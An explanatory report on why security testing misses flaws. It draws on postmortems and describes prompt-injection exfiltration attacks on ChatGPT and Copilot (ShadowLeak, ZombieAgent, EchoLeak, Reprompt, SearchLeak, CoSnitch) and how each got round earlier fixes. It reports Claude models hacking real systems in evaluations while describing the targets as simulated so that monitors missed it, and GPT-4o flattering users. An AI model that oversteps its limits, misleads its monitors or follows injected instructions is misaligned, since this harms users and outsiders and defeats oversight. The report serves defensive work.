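Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, described the original experiments. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students did not know what had happened. Others read that one of the outcomes had occurred, although in most cases this was false. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than the other students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

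Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students read in one sentence of the account that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed that the British had won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. A reviewer may similarly take the words "external invitations" in an old design document for an obvious warning, though they were one line among hundreds when the document was written.

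Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how others without the information had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. A coverage reviewer has a similar task when judging a colleague's test plan.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore what they knew. Many studies have found hindsight bias in other settings, so the effect is probably real. But its size is uncertain, so subtracting 10.8 points from a security engineer's estimate would not reliably correct it.

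A better safeguard is to ask people who don't know the outcome. Suppose the assistant had twelve untested routes when the company released the calendar feature. The company gives the list, the old threat model and the research available at the time to three engineers who haven't heard about the report, and each chooses four routes to test. If they chose at random, all three would pick invitations only 4% of the time, so a unanimous choice would be good evidence that the danger was visible in advance. If nobody picked invitations, the reviewers should reconsider their verdict. This method works only while the flaw is secret, so the company should use it early.

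Self-interest, like hindsight, can bias the answer. The people who wrote the tests may prefer to believe that nobody could have found the flaw, and so may a manager who cut their budget. Someone from another team should therefore make the final judgment. Fischhoff called it "both unfair and self-defeating" to punish people for errors in a fallible system without improving the system. Testers who expect punishment will also have less reason to keep the records that a review needs.

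### What many reports show together

Reviewing a year of missed flaws together can show a pattern, while a single miss may be bad luck. NIST recommends analysing root causes over time to find such patterns. Suppose outsiders found 15 flaws last year that the email company's staff had not, and seven came through untested parts of the product. If the company added all seven parts after launch, the gaps in testing probably share one cause, a faulty release process. The company could fix it by requiring tests for every new part before release.

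Companies can also track the share of flaws that outsiders find first. Browsers provide the best long-term data on outside reports. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers more than a decade of security reports for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome. Outsiders filed 12,221 of Chromium's 25,358 valid reports (48%) and 1,837 of Firefox's 6,066 (30%). These figures include duplicates, so they only approximate the share that outsiders found first.

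The share is easy to misread because it rises if internal tests get worse, but also if a company raises its bounties or outsiders get better tools. A company could bring the share to zero by refusing all outside reports. The share is more informative when it covers one product over a short period with unchanged bounty rules, and when the company breaks it down by why its tests missed each vulnerability.

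### How many flaws has nobody found?

Two lists of flaws can also give a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch are marked. If most are, the lake probably holds few unmarked fish.

In software, the internal list serves as the first catch and the external list as the second. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that the estimated total is higher when most defects were each found by only one inspector than when several inspectors found the same ones.

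Suppose the email company's staff found 40 flaws over a year, outsiders found 25, and 10 were on both lists. The staff therefore found 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40%. If they found the same share of all flaws, their 40 findings are 40% of the total:

Estimated total = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

The lists together contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 45 that nobody has found. Outsiders alone found 15 of the 55 and may have found some of the 10 shared flaws first, so they were first to find between 27% and 45% of the known flaws.

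With counts this small, statisticians often use Chapman's correction, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives as:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of flaws on both. The result is about 96, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 60 to 132. Even if every assumption holds, there could be anywhere from about 5 to 77 undiscovered flaws.

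The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as the same flaw. If the engineers decide that two of the ten matches were different vulnerabilities, the uncorrected estimate rises from 100 to 125. They can ask whether one fix would stop both attacks, as with duplicate reports. They also have to record an outside report of a known flaw as a match.

### Why the estimate is often wrong

The calculation assumes that the two groups find flaws independently, so that the staff finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that outsiders find it too. This assumption often fails because some flaws are easier to find than others. For example, the product might have 100 flaws, half of them easy to find. If the staff find 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and outsiders find 45% and 5%, the lists still contain 40 and 25 flaws, but about 16 appear on both. The formula then gives a total of about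 63 flaws, with 14 undiscovered, when 51 are actually undiscovered.

Shared tools can make a product look safer than it is. Cloudflare warns that a single model tends to examine code "through the exact same lens". If the red team and the outsiders use the same model to search for flaws, they will probably find and miss many of the same ones.

When the groups look in different places, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws involve email and 50 involve the calendar. The staff test only email and find 40 flaws. Outsiders find 5 in email and 20 in the calendar. About four flaws will be on both lists, so the estimate is 250. Atefi and colleagues found significant differences between insiders' and outsiders' reports for both browsers, including in the type of weakness and the affected component. Such differences are a good reason to have a bounty programme, but they undermine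 the assumption that the two groups find flaws independently.

Quick fixes also reduce the overlap, because a flaw that staff repair before outsiders can find it can't appear on both lists. The estimate will then be too high. The company should count only flaws that were in the product for the whole time both groups were looking.

These errors are not visible in the result. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate the number of entries missing from an agent's logs in an experiment where the true number was known. When both lists came from logs that lost data in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. When the logs were combined with a different kind of record, the final state of the system, the interval contained the true count in 269 runs. The method can therefore work well, but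 only if the sources fail for different reasons.

More elaborate versions allow for some flaws being easier to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies several of them to software testing by large groups, and its worked example uses six rounds of results. The email company has only two lists, too few to check whether the estimate's assumptions hold. The estimate of 45 undiscovered flaws is therefore safer to treat as a sign that many probably remain than as a target for the red team.

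A more direct check is to plant flaws, as Briand and colleagues did when they tested capture-recapture on documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The email company could restore 20 old vulnerabilities in a private copy of the assistant and ask testers who have never seen them to search it. If they find 12, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. The rate for unknown flaws is probably lower, because somebody has already found every planted flaw once.

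## What have companies found when they asked why their tests missed a problem?

The email company can use a detection rate to measure how much its tests miss, but it has to study individual misses to learn why they happen. Four published reviews do this in detail. They cover a flaw in a cryptography library, a chatbot that became too flattering, another chatbot that gave worse answers for several weeks, and AI models that broke into real computers during tests.

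### A simple flaw in a heavily tested library

Network Security Services (NSS) is a cryptography library that Mozilla maintains. When NSS verified a digital signature, it copied the signature into a 2,048-byte space without checking that it would fit. A longer signature overwrote the neighbouring memory, including pointers that determine which code the program runs next. The code had been exploitable since 2012, and nobody reported it until Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero found it in 2021.

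In *This shouldn't have happened*, Ormandy (2021) asks how a mistake as basic as the overflow in Mozilla's NSS code lasted so long. Mozilla had an extensive test suite and used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing service, had covered NSS since at least 2014, and a commercial tool had been scanning the source code since 2008. The tests ran the vulnerable code often, and Mozilla's memory checker could easily have detected the overflow if any test had caused one.

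Ormandy gives three reasons why none did:

- The fuzzers tested each component separately. One of them created objects that might have exposed the flaw, confirmed that NSS could decode them, and discarded them without using them to check a signature.
- The fuzzers limited inputs to 10,000 bytes, although NSS has no such limit.
- The coverage statistics, which show how much of the code the tests run, combined the results of all the fuzzers. The ones that reached the vulnerable code used fixed certificates, so they could never have supplied an oversized signature.

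The size limit probably mattered least, since a few kilobytes were enough to trigger the flaw. The combined statistics were more harmful because they hid the missing end-to-end test. Anyone who looked up the vulnerable code in them would have seen, correctly, that the fuzzers ran it extensively.

Ormandy recommended passing the decoded objects on to the functions that use them, raising the size limit to about 16.8 million bytes, and reporting coverage separately for each fuzzer. He had found the flaw with his own experimental fuzzer but thought even rudimentary fuzzing could have found it. He still wrote that "the vendor did everything right". This praise seems generous given the three gaps he lists, but it fits a company that had invested heavily in testing and had good figures from it.

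The email company could be misled in the same way. Suppose its red team sends hostile text in emails, while its product engineers use harmless invitations to check that the assistant reads meeting times correctly. A combined report would list both invitations and hostile text as tested, even though nobody had sent the assistant a hostile invitation.

Ormandy could review another company's tests because NSS is open source and anyone can read its fuzzers. Few AI companies publish their tests this way, so the other three reviews come from the companies themselves.

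### When good scores outweigh testers' doubts

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describe the tests each company had and why those tests missed the problems. Neither is a security review. Users had complained about a model's behaviour and the quality of its answers, and no attacker was involved in either case.

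In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

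OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Automated evaluations covered skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Experts spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated results were generally good and the users seemed to like the new model, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called the decision "the wrong call".

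None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test had a subtler weakness. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI thinks the signal probably made the model more agreeable. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the good result was poor evidence that the signal was harmless. OpenAI does not state this connection, but it follows from the company's description. A security team would make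 a similar mistake if it trained a model to resist one set of attacks and then tested it on the same set.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI should have listened to its experts. They were right this time, but the company doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about half of all releases, those doubts were weak evidence of a problem with this one. A company can learn how well testers' doubts predict problems by recording them at each release, along with what happened afterwards. Until then, delaying a release for a few days to investigate a specific doubt seems a minor disruption compared with withdrawing a model from everyone who uses it.

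OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results look good. The software developer Willison (2025) had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin" but compared this later one to a good postmortem, the review engineers write after a service fails.

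### Faults that average scores hide

In early August 2025, some Claude users began to complain that its answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. In late August, after the complaints had become more frequent, it opened an investigation and eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some people received many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

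The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. Anthropic's engineers had unknowingly hidden the third bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the deeper bug.

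Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks failed. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company had also relied too much on "noisy evaluations", whose scores vary by chance. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

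Noise can hide such a bug, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them get wrong answers, the expected score falls by only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. If 16% go to the wrong server, the score falls by about 13 points, which is obvious. But the benchmark can reveal this drop only if its questions pass through the same routing system as customers' requests. A test that contacts a correctly configured server directly would still give a score of about 80%.

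Anthropic responded to both problems by developing evaluations that can better distinguish working systems from broken ones and adding a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. The character check may be the most useful model for security testing. A working system almost never inserts Thai into an English answer, so even a few cases stand out, though they would barely change an average score. Data leaks are similar. If the email assistant handles 997 of 1,000 test messages correctly but leaks private mail in the other three, a score of 99.7% would obscure the leaks, which matter most.

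### Another company's disclosure prompts a search

In July 2026, Anthropic found a problem that nobody had complained about. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents, the earliest from April. In six runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The instructions for these tests told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the tests. Neither company had noticed, and neither had the two affected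 organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach by then.

Anthropic lists several checks that could have exposed the problem earlier, including verifying the network settings before each test, monitoring the runs as they happened, and reviewing more of the transcripts or network logs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company already watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. A random 5% sample of transcripts has about a one in four chance of including any of six bad runs, and the reviewer must then recognise the problem.

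Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the problem was hard to recognise. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitoring software that looks for suspicious activity is little help because most activity in a hacking test is suspicious. In one test, the supposedly fictional target shared its name with a real website. Irregular normally checks for this but had missed the little-known site. It now wants to repeat the check before each run, since someone may register a matching name after the test is written.

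Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, the company noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that these transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then ran a much wider search. A simple scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all the known cases is reassuring, but less so because the search's designers already knew what those cases looked like. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

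In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. The models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had taken harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

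The revised diagnosis revealed a second gap in Anthropic's testing besides the open network connection, so closing the connection would not have been enough. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that the models could behave this badly. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets, and it has now added one. Among other changes, it built a monitor that can block an attempted escape before it happens, and it asked outside testers to verify that their environments are sealed.

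Some of the new safeguards have gaps too. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the most serious incident, because Claude described the targets as simulated in its reasoning and the monitors treated this as true. A company that wants to know whether a new test would have caught an old failure should run it on the old records, as Anthropic did.

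### Which causes recur?

The table compares four possible causes across the reviews. The classification is this report's own, and "not reported" does not mean the cause was absent.

| Possible cause | NSS | GPT-4o update | Claude's worse answers | Claude's hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end-to-end test | Yes; fuzzers discarded objects before NSS used them | No; OpenAI tested the finished model | Partly; tests did not run continuously on customer systems | Yes; nobody fully checked that the environment was sealed |
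| Reassuring overall figures | Yes; combined coverage | Yes; evaluations and A/B results | Yes; benchmark scores | Not reported |
| Warnings that carried too little weight | Not reported | Yes; experts' unease | Partly; users' complaints took weeks to prompt an investigation | Not reported |
| Test settings unlike real use | Yes; an artificial size limit | Not reported | Yes; tests missed the routing fault | Yes; the environment did not match its description |

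Three of the four cases involved reassuring figures, all of which were accurate. The tests ran the vulnerable NSS code, users liked the new GPT-4o, and Claude performed acceptably on benchmarks. The mistake was to treat these results as evidence about something they didn't measure. More tests of the same kind would have made the figures more precise without correcting that mistake.

End-to-end testing would probably have exposed the NSS flaw. OpenAI tested its complete model but had no measure of sycophancy, so its tests did not catch that problem. The email company needs both a test that runs a malicious invitation through the whole assistant and a grader that checks for leaks.

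The four problems also lasted for very different lengths of time. OpenAI recognised its mistake within two days of completing the release, and Anthropic's quality bugs lasted up to about six weeks on some platforms. The break-ins went unnoticed for up to seven months, and the NSS flaw was exploitable for nine years. Four cases can't establish a rule, but one plausible explanation is that users usually don't notice security flaws. They do notice when a chatbot flatters them or answers in the wrong language, so their complaints can make up for inadequate tests. A company used to learning about faults from its customers may therefore discover security flaws too late.

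### Has anyone reviewed a missed prompt injection?

We found no published review in which a company reconstructs its old tests and explains why they missed a prompt injection, though one may exist. The closest is *Post-mortem* (2026) by Cline, which makes an AI coding tool.

In December 2025 Cline set up an AI agent to sort the reports people filed about its software on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so hostile text in a report could make the agent run an attacker's code. The attacker could then reach the credentials Cline used to publish new versions. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published the flaw on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable system within half an hour.

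Cline also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. A management page showed no active credentials, so the staff thought they had succeeded. Eight days later, somebody used the surviving credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which remained available for about eight hours. This version installed a separate, harmless program on users' computers.

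Cline is candid about all this, and its changes address the problems it describes. It now tests whether a cancelled credential still works instead of trusting the management page, and it is setting deadlines for responding to vulnerability reports. It also hired outside firms to look for gaps in its release systems. But while Cline explains why it responded late, it doesn't explain why it failed to find the flaw first. It doesn't say whether anyone tested the agent with hostile text before switching it on, or whether a security engineer reviewed the design.

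Companies have published too few reviews for outsiders to tell which causes account for most missed prompt injections. The main problem may be untested routes such as calendar invitations, or companies may more often use weak attacks or too few tries. The answer would affect how the email company should spend its testing budget, but for now the company has to rely on its own records. The published cases are also an unusual selection, because companies that quietly fix a flaw have less reason to explain it. OpenAI and Anthropic explained their quality problems after users had noticed them, and Anthropic searched for break-ins after a competitor had disclosed one.

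Companies may also have good reasons for silence. A detailed account of what a company failed to test could help attackers while the gap remains open, and lawyers may worry about how it would look in court. The first reason no longer applies once the company has closed the gap. In its September account, Anthropic named the kind of exercise its tests had lacked and said it had since added one. A company could describe a missed prompt injection at that level of detail without publishing the attack.

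## Should the fix stop one attack or the whole class?

While some of the email company's staff work out why its tests missed the calendar flaw, others have to replace the emergency measures with a lasting fix. They could filter out the reporter's wording or train the model to ignore it, but either fix would be narrow, blocking the reported attack and little else. They could also stop the assistant from ever reading invitations from strangers, which would remove the route the attack used. This would block any attack in such an invitation, whatever its wording, but the same text might still work in a shared document.

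A third approach is to accept that some hostile text will fool the assistant, and to limit what it can do when that happens. The approval step for messages to new addresses is one such limit. If the limits cover every way the assistant can send data out, they also protect against attacks through documents and emails, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses these attacks in terms of a source and a sink. The source is the attacker's way of influencing the system. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending data to a third party. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer also limits refunds in software. OpenAI adds that filters for hostile text usually miss the more developed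 attacks, because spotting them is about as hard as spotting a lie.

Engineers generally have more control over the sink, the channel through which data leaves, than over the other conditions that make data theft possible. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, lists three conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to get data out. An email assistant needs private data to be useful, and it is exposed to text that could be hostile whenever a stranger writes. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, which covers another flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, similarly argues that the outgoing channel is the only part where enforcement is realistic.

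### How ZombieAgent got round the fix for ShadowLeak

In 2025 the security company Radware reported two related attacks on ChatGPT. ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, an agent for long research tasks. Hostile instructions in an email could make the agent take data from the user's inbox and send it from OpenAI's own servers to an attacker. ZombieAgent did much the same after OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak.

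Most of the dates below come from Radware (2025) and Radware's *ZombieAgent*. The August patch date comes from ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | Radware reports ShadowLeak to OpenAI |
| Early August | OpenAI patches ShadowLeak |
| 3 September | OpenAI tells Radware about the fix |
| 18 September | Radware publishes ShadowLeak |
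| 26 September | Radware reports ZombieAgent through the bounty platform Bugcrowd |
| 29 September | Radware sends a stronger version, which it says works every time |
| 30 September | Bugcrowd reproduces the attack and forwards the report to OpenAI |
| 28 October | Bugcrowd contacts OpenAI again after an inquiry from Radware |
| 16 December | OpenAI fixes ZombieAgent |

In earlier attacks of this kind, the agent added private data to a web address that the attacker controlled. When the agent opened the address, the data appeared in the attacker's logs. Radware writes that OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter any address it was given. For ZombieAgent, Radware supplied a set of complete addresses, and the agent revealed the data through its choice of which ones to open. The new rule allowed this because the agent didn't alter any of the addresses.

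The first fix was too narrow because it banned only one way of putting data into a web request. Users needed a guarantee that an agent's requests would not reveal their private data to a stranger.

A second safeguard had a similar gap. ChatGPT can store facts about a user in its Memory feature and read outside accounts, such as Gmail, through Connectors. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using Memory in a chat after it had used Connectors, so that a hostile email couldn't plant lasting instructions. Radware found that an attack still worked in the reverse order, so users had given up a useful combination of features and were still exposed. A hostile file could plant instructions in Memory, and ChatGPT would read them at the start of a later chat and then open the attacker's email.

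The narrow fix was not especially quick either. OpenAI took about seven weeks to patch ShadowLeak, if the August date is right, and Radware reported a bypass, ZombieAgent, 23 days after hearing of the fix. One of the ShadowLeak researchers also reported ZombieAgent, and presumably knew where to look. But Radware had published ShadowLeak eight days earlier, so other people could have started looking too.

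Bugcrowd confirmed ZombieAgent within four days, and OpenAI fixed it 77 days later. Outsiders can't tell whether the report waited in a queue for part of that time or OpenAI spent it building a more general fix.

### What Safe Url changes

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a more general measure called Safe Url. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations or accounts, crawls the public web and builds an index of the addresses it finds. An agent can open an address by itself only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

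An address with a user's private data attached to the end is very unlikely to be in such an index, so the check should catch attacks like ShadowLeak. It should also catch the finished addresses in ZombieAgent, unless the crawler had already found them. Some information can still leak, because even a choice between public addresses can reveal something. OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's data.

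OpenAI says it did not rely on the obvious alternative, a list of trusted websites, because many trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere. A request can therefore start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. Tenable, another security company, had exploited this weakness in an earlier ChatGPT check that always allowed links to Microsoft's search engine Bing. The Claude flaw that Rehberger reported also depended on a trusted destination, Anthropic's own file upload service.

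Neither of OpenAI's two posts names ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent. The second describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, in which the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails. The attack, probably ShadowLeak, worked half the time in testing. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, an automated news summary, connects ZombieAgent to a rule that the agent may open links from emails only if they appear in a public index. That sounds like Safe Url, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in either post.

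The measure means users may have to approve even useful links. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a link to a car search service that includes the user's home city, London. The link is useful because it contains this personal information, but OpenAI may ask the user to approve it for the same reason. ChatGPT also asks users to confirm every link to websites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them. OpenAI recognises that frequent warnings can teach people to click through without thinking, and uses this as one argument against a short list of trusted sites.

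Safe Url also covers only some of the ways data can leave a system. OpenAI applies it to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, and uses a similar approach for small apps inside ChatGPT. An email assistant can send data in an ordinary message without opening a web address, so the email company would need a separate control for outgoing mail.

### EchoLeak and its first fix

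Microsoft's first fix for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also had a problem, but the company found it before anyone published the attack. The security start-up Aim Security discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot would later read and follow, putting private data in a web address that led to the attacker.

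*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further security problems around the flaw in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft had finished. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a flaw. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

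The April and May dates come from Gruss. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw, that no customers were affected and that it was adding more layers of defence. It did not explain what the April fix had missed. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* also reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw.

If Gruss's account is accurate, some of the delay was worthwhile. If Aim had published in April, attackers could have studied a description of EchoLeak while related attacks still worked. But during the five-month wait, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it against customers who knew nothing about it.

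### Are the later Copilot attacks recurrences?

In 2026 the data security company Varonis published three more attacks on Copilot, called Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Microsoft uses the Copilot name for several products, and the attacks differ in important ways, so the three are not simply repeats of EchoLeak.

The table draws on three accounts by Varonis: *Reprompt* (2026), *SearchLeak* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026). Some dates come from Windows Central (2026), Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked* and Microsoft's advisories.

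| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal |
| How instructions got in | An email | A link that contained a prompt | A link that contained a prompt | A link that contained a prompt; also web pages |
| What the victim did | Nothing beyond normal use | Clicked the link | Clicked the link | Clicked the link, or asked for a summary of a page |
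| Safeguard that failed | Several, which Microsoft has not described | A check that covered only the first web request | A filter that cleaned Copilot's answer too late | A barrier to running prompts automatically |
| How data got out | In a web address | In an address that Copilot opened | In an image address that Bing passed on | In an address that Copilot opened |
| Reported | January 2025 | August 2025 | Not given | December 2025 |
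| Fixed | By 11 June 2025 | By 13 January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | Partly in February 2026, fully by 18 August |

Strictly speaking, a flaw recurs when it returns to a product after the vendor has fixed it. None of the three clearly meets that definition.

SearchLeak affected the same family of products as EchoLeak, and both attacks hid data in a web address. But the instructions arrived differently, and SearchLeak relied on two web security bugs, both of types that Varonis notes are well known. The browser began loading an image while Copilot was still writing its answer, before the filter had made the answer safe. Microsoft's rules allowed images from Bing, and a Bing feature then contacted the attacker's server.

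SearchLeak has more in common with Reprompt. Both began with a link that put the attacker's instructions into Copilot as a prompt. Varonis had said in January that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers. It was later surprised to find that this first step also worked in Enterprise Search, though the complete Reprompt attack may not have. This was a known weakness in a second product, much like the Claude flaw that reappeared in Cowork.

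CoSnitch comes closest to a recurrence, because it affected the same product as Reprompt, began with the same kind of link and also sent data out in a web address that Copilot opened. But it is hard to call it one, because Varonis reported it in December 2025 (November, according to Techzine), before Microsoft had finished fixing Reprompt. Microsoft had two reports about overlapping weaknesses open at once, and closed one seven months before the other.

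CoSnitch also had new parts. One was an undocumented setting that made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded, without the user pressing Enter. Varonis learned of it by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt couldn't run automatically. Another let a hostile web page write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary, and removing prompts from links would not have stopped it.

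Techzine describes CoSnitch as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, but Varonis places it in Copilot Personal, and Microsoft's advisory lists the product as "Copilot Web". Anyone relying on Techzine's description would wrongly count CoSnitch as a third flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, after EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

Microsoft's advisories add little about causes. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the record for SearchLeak, gives a general category of flaw, a Critical rating and a statement that Microsoft has fully mitigated the problem. It does not specify which of the three weaknesses Microsoft fixed. Varonis says the attack needed all three, so fixing any one would have stopped it but left the other two available for another attack.

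The CoSnitch advisory lists three finders, including a Microsoft employee, but does not give the date when that employee found the flaw. If it was before Varonis's report, CoSnitch was partly a flaw that Microsoft already knew about, and the conclusion of the coverage review would be different.

Microsoft could probably have disrupted all three attacks by restricting what links could do in Copilot. Techzine reports that in February 2026, as a first response to CoSnitch, Microsoft stopped links from placing text in Copilot's input box. Doing this in every Copilot product soon after the Reprompt report in August 2025 would have removed SearchLeak's first step and CoSnitch's main route. Microsoft may have had reason to hesitate, since such links are a common convenience in AI products. It could have kept most of that convenience by requiring users to read the text and press Enter, as long as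 no forgotten setting could skip that step.

### Looking for variants before closing a report

These cases suggest how the email company's engineers could search for variants before they close the calendar report. They start by describing the weakness without mentioning the reporter's text. For the calendar flaw, they might write that content from a stranger can make the assistant send private data to someone the user did not choose. They then change each part of the attack in turn:

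- **The way in.** Does the same text work in an email attachment, a shared document or a contact's name? Can a link put text into the assistant?
- **The way out.** If the approval step covers new messages, can the assistant still leak data in a reply to the invitation, in a web address or in a calendar entry that other people can see?
- **Order and repetition.** Reprompt worked because Copilot checked only the first request, and ZombieAgent because OpenAI had blocked only one order of using two features. The engineers should repeat each blocked action and reverse each blocked sequence.
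- **Timing.** Can anything leave before a filter has finished, as in SearchLeak?
- **Other products.** Do these changed attacks work on any of the related products that the engineers listed during containment?

The number of combinations grows quickly. With five ways in, four ways out and three orderings, the engineers have 60 combinations to test. Trying each one 20 times takes 1,200 tries, or 100 hours of machine time at five minutes each, and they could still easily miss attacks that rarely work. Automated tools help. For example, OpenAI uses a model trained to look for new exploits against its browser agent, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes.

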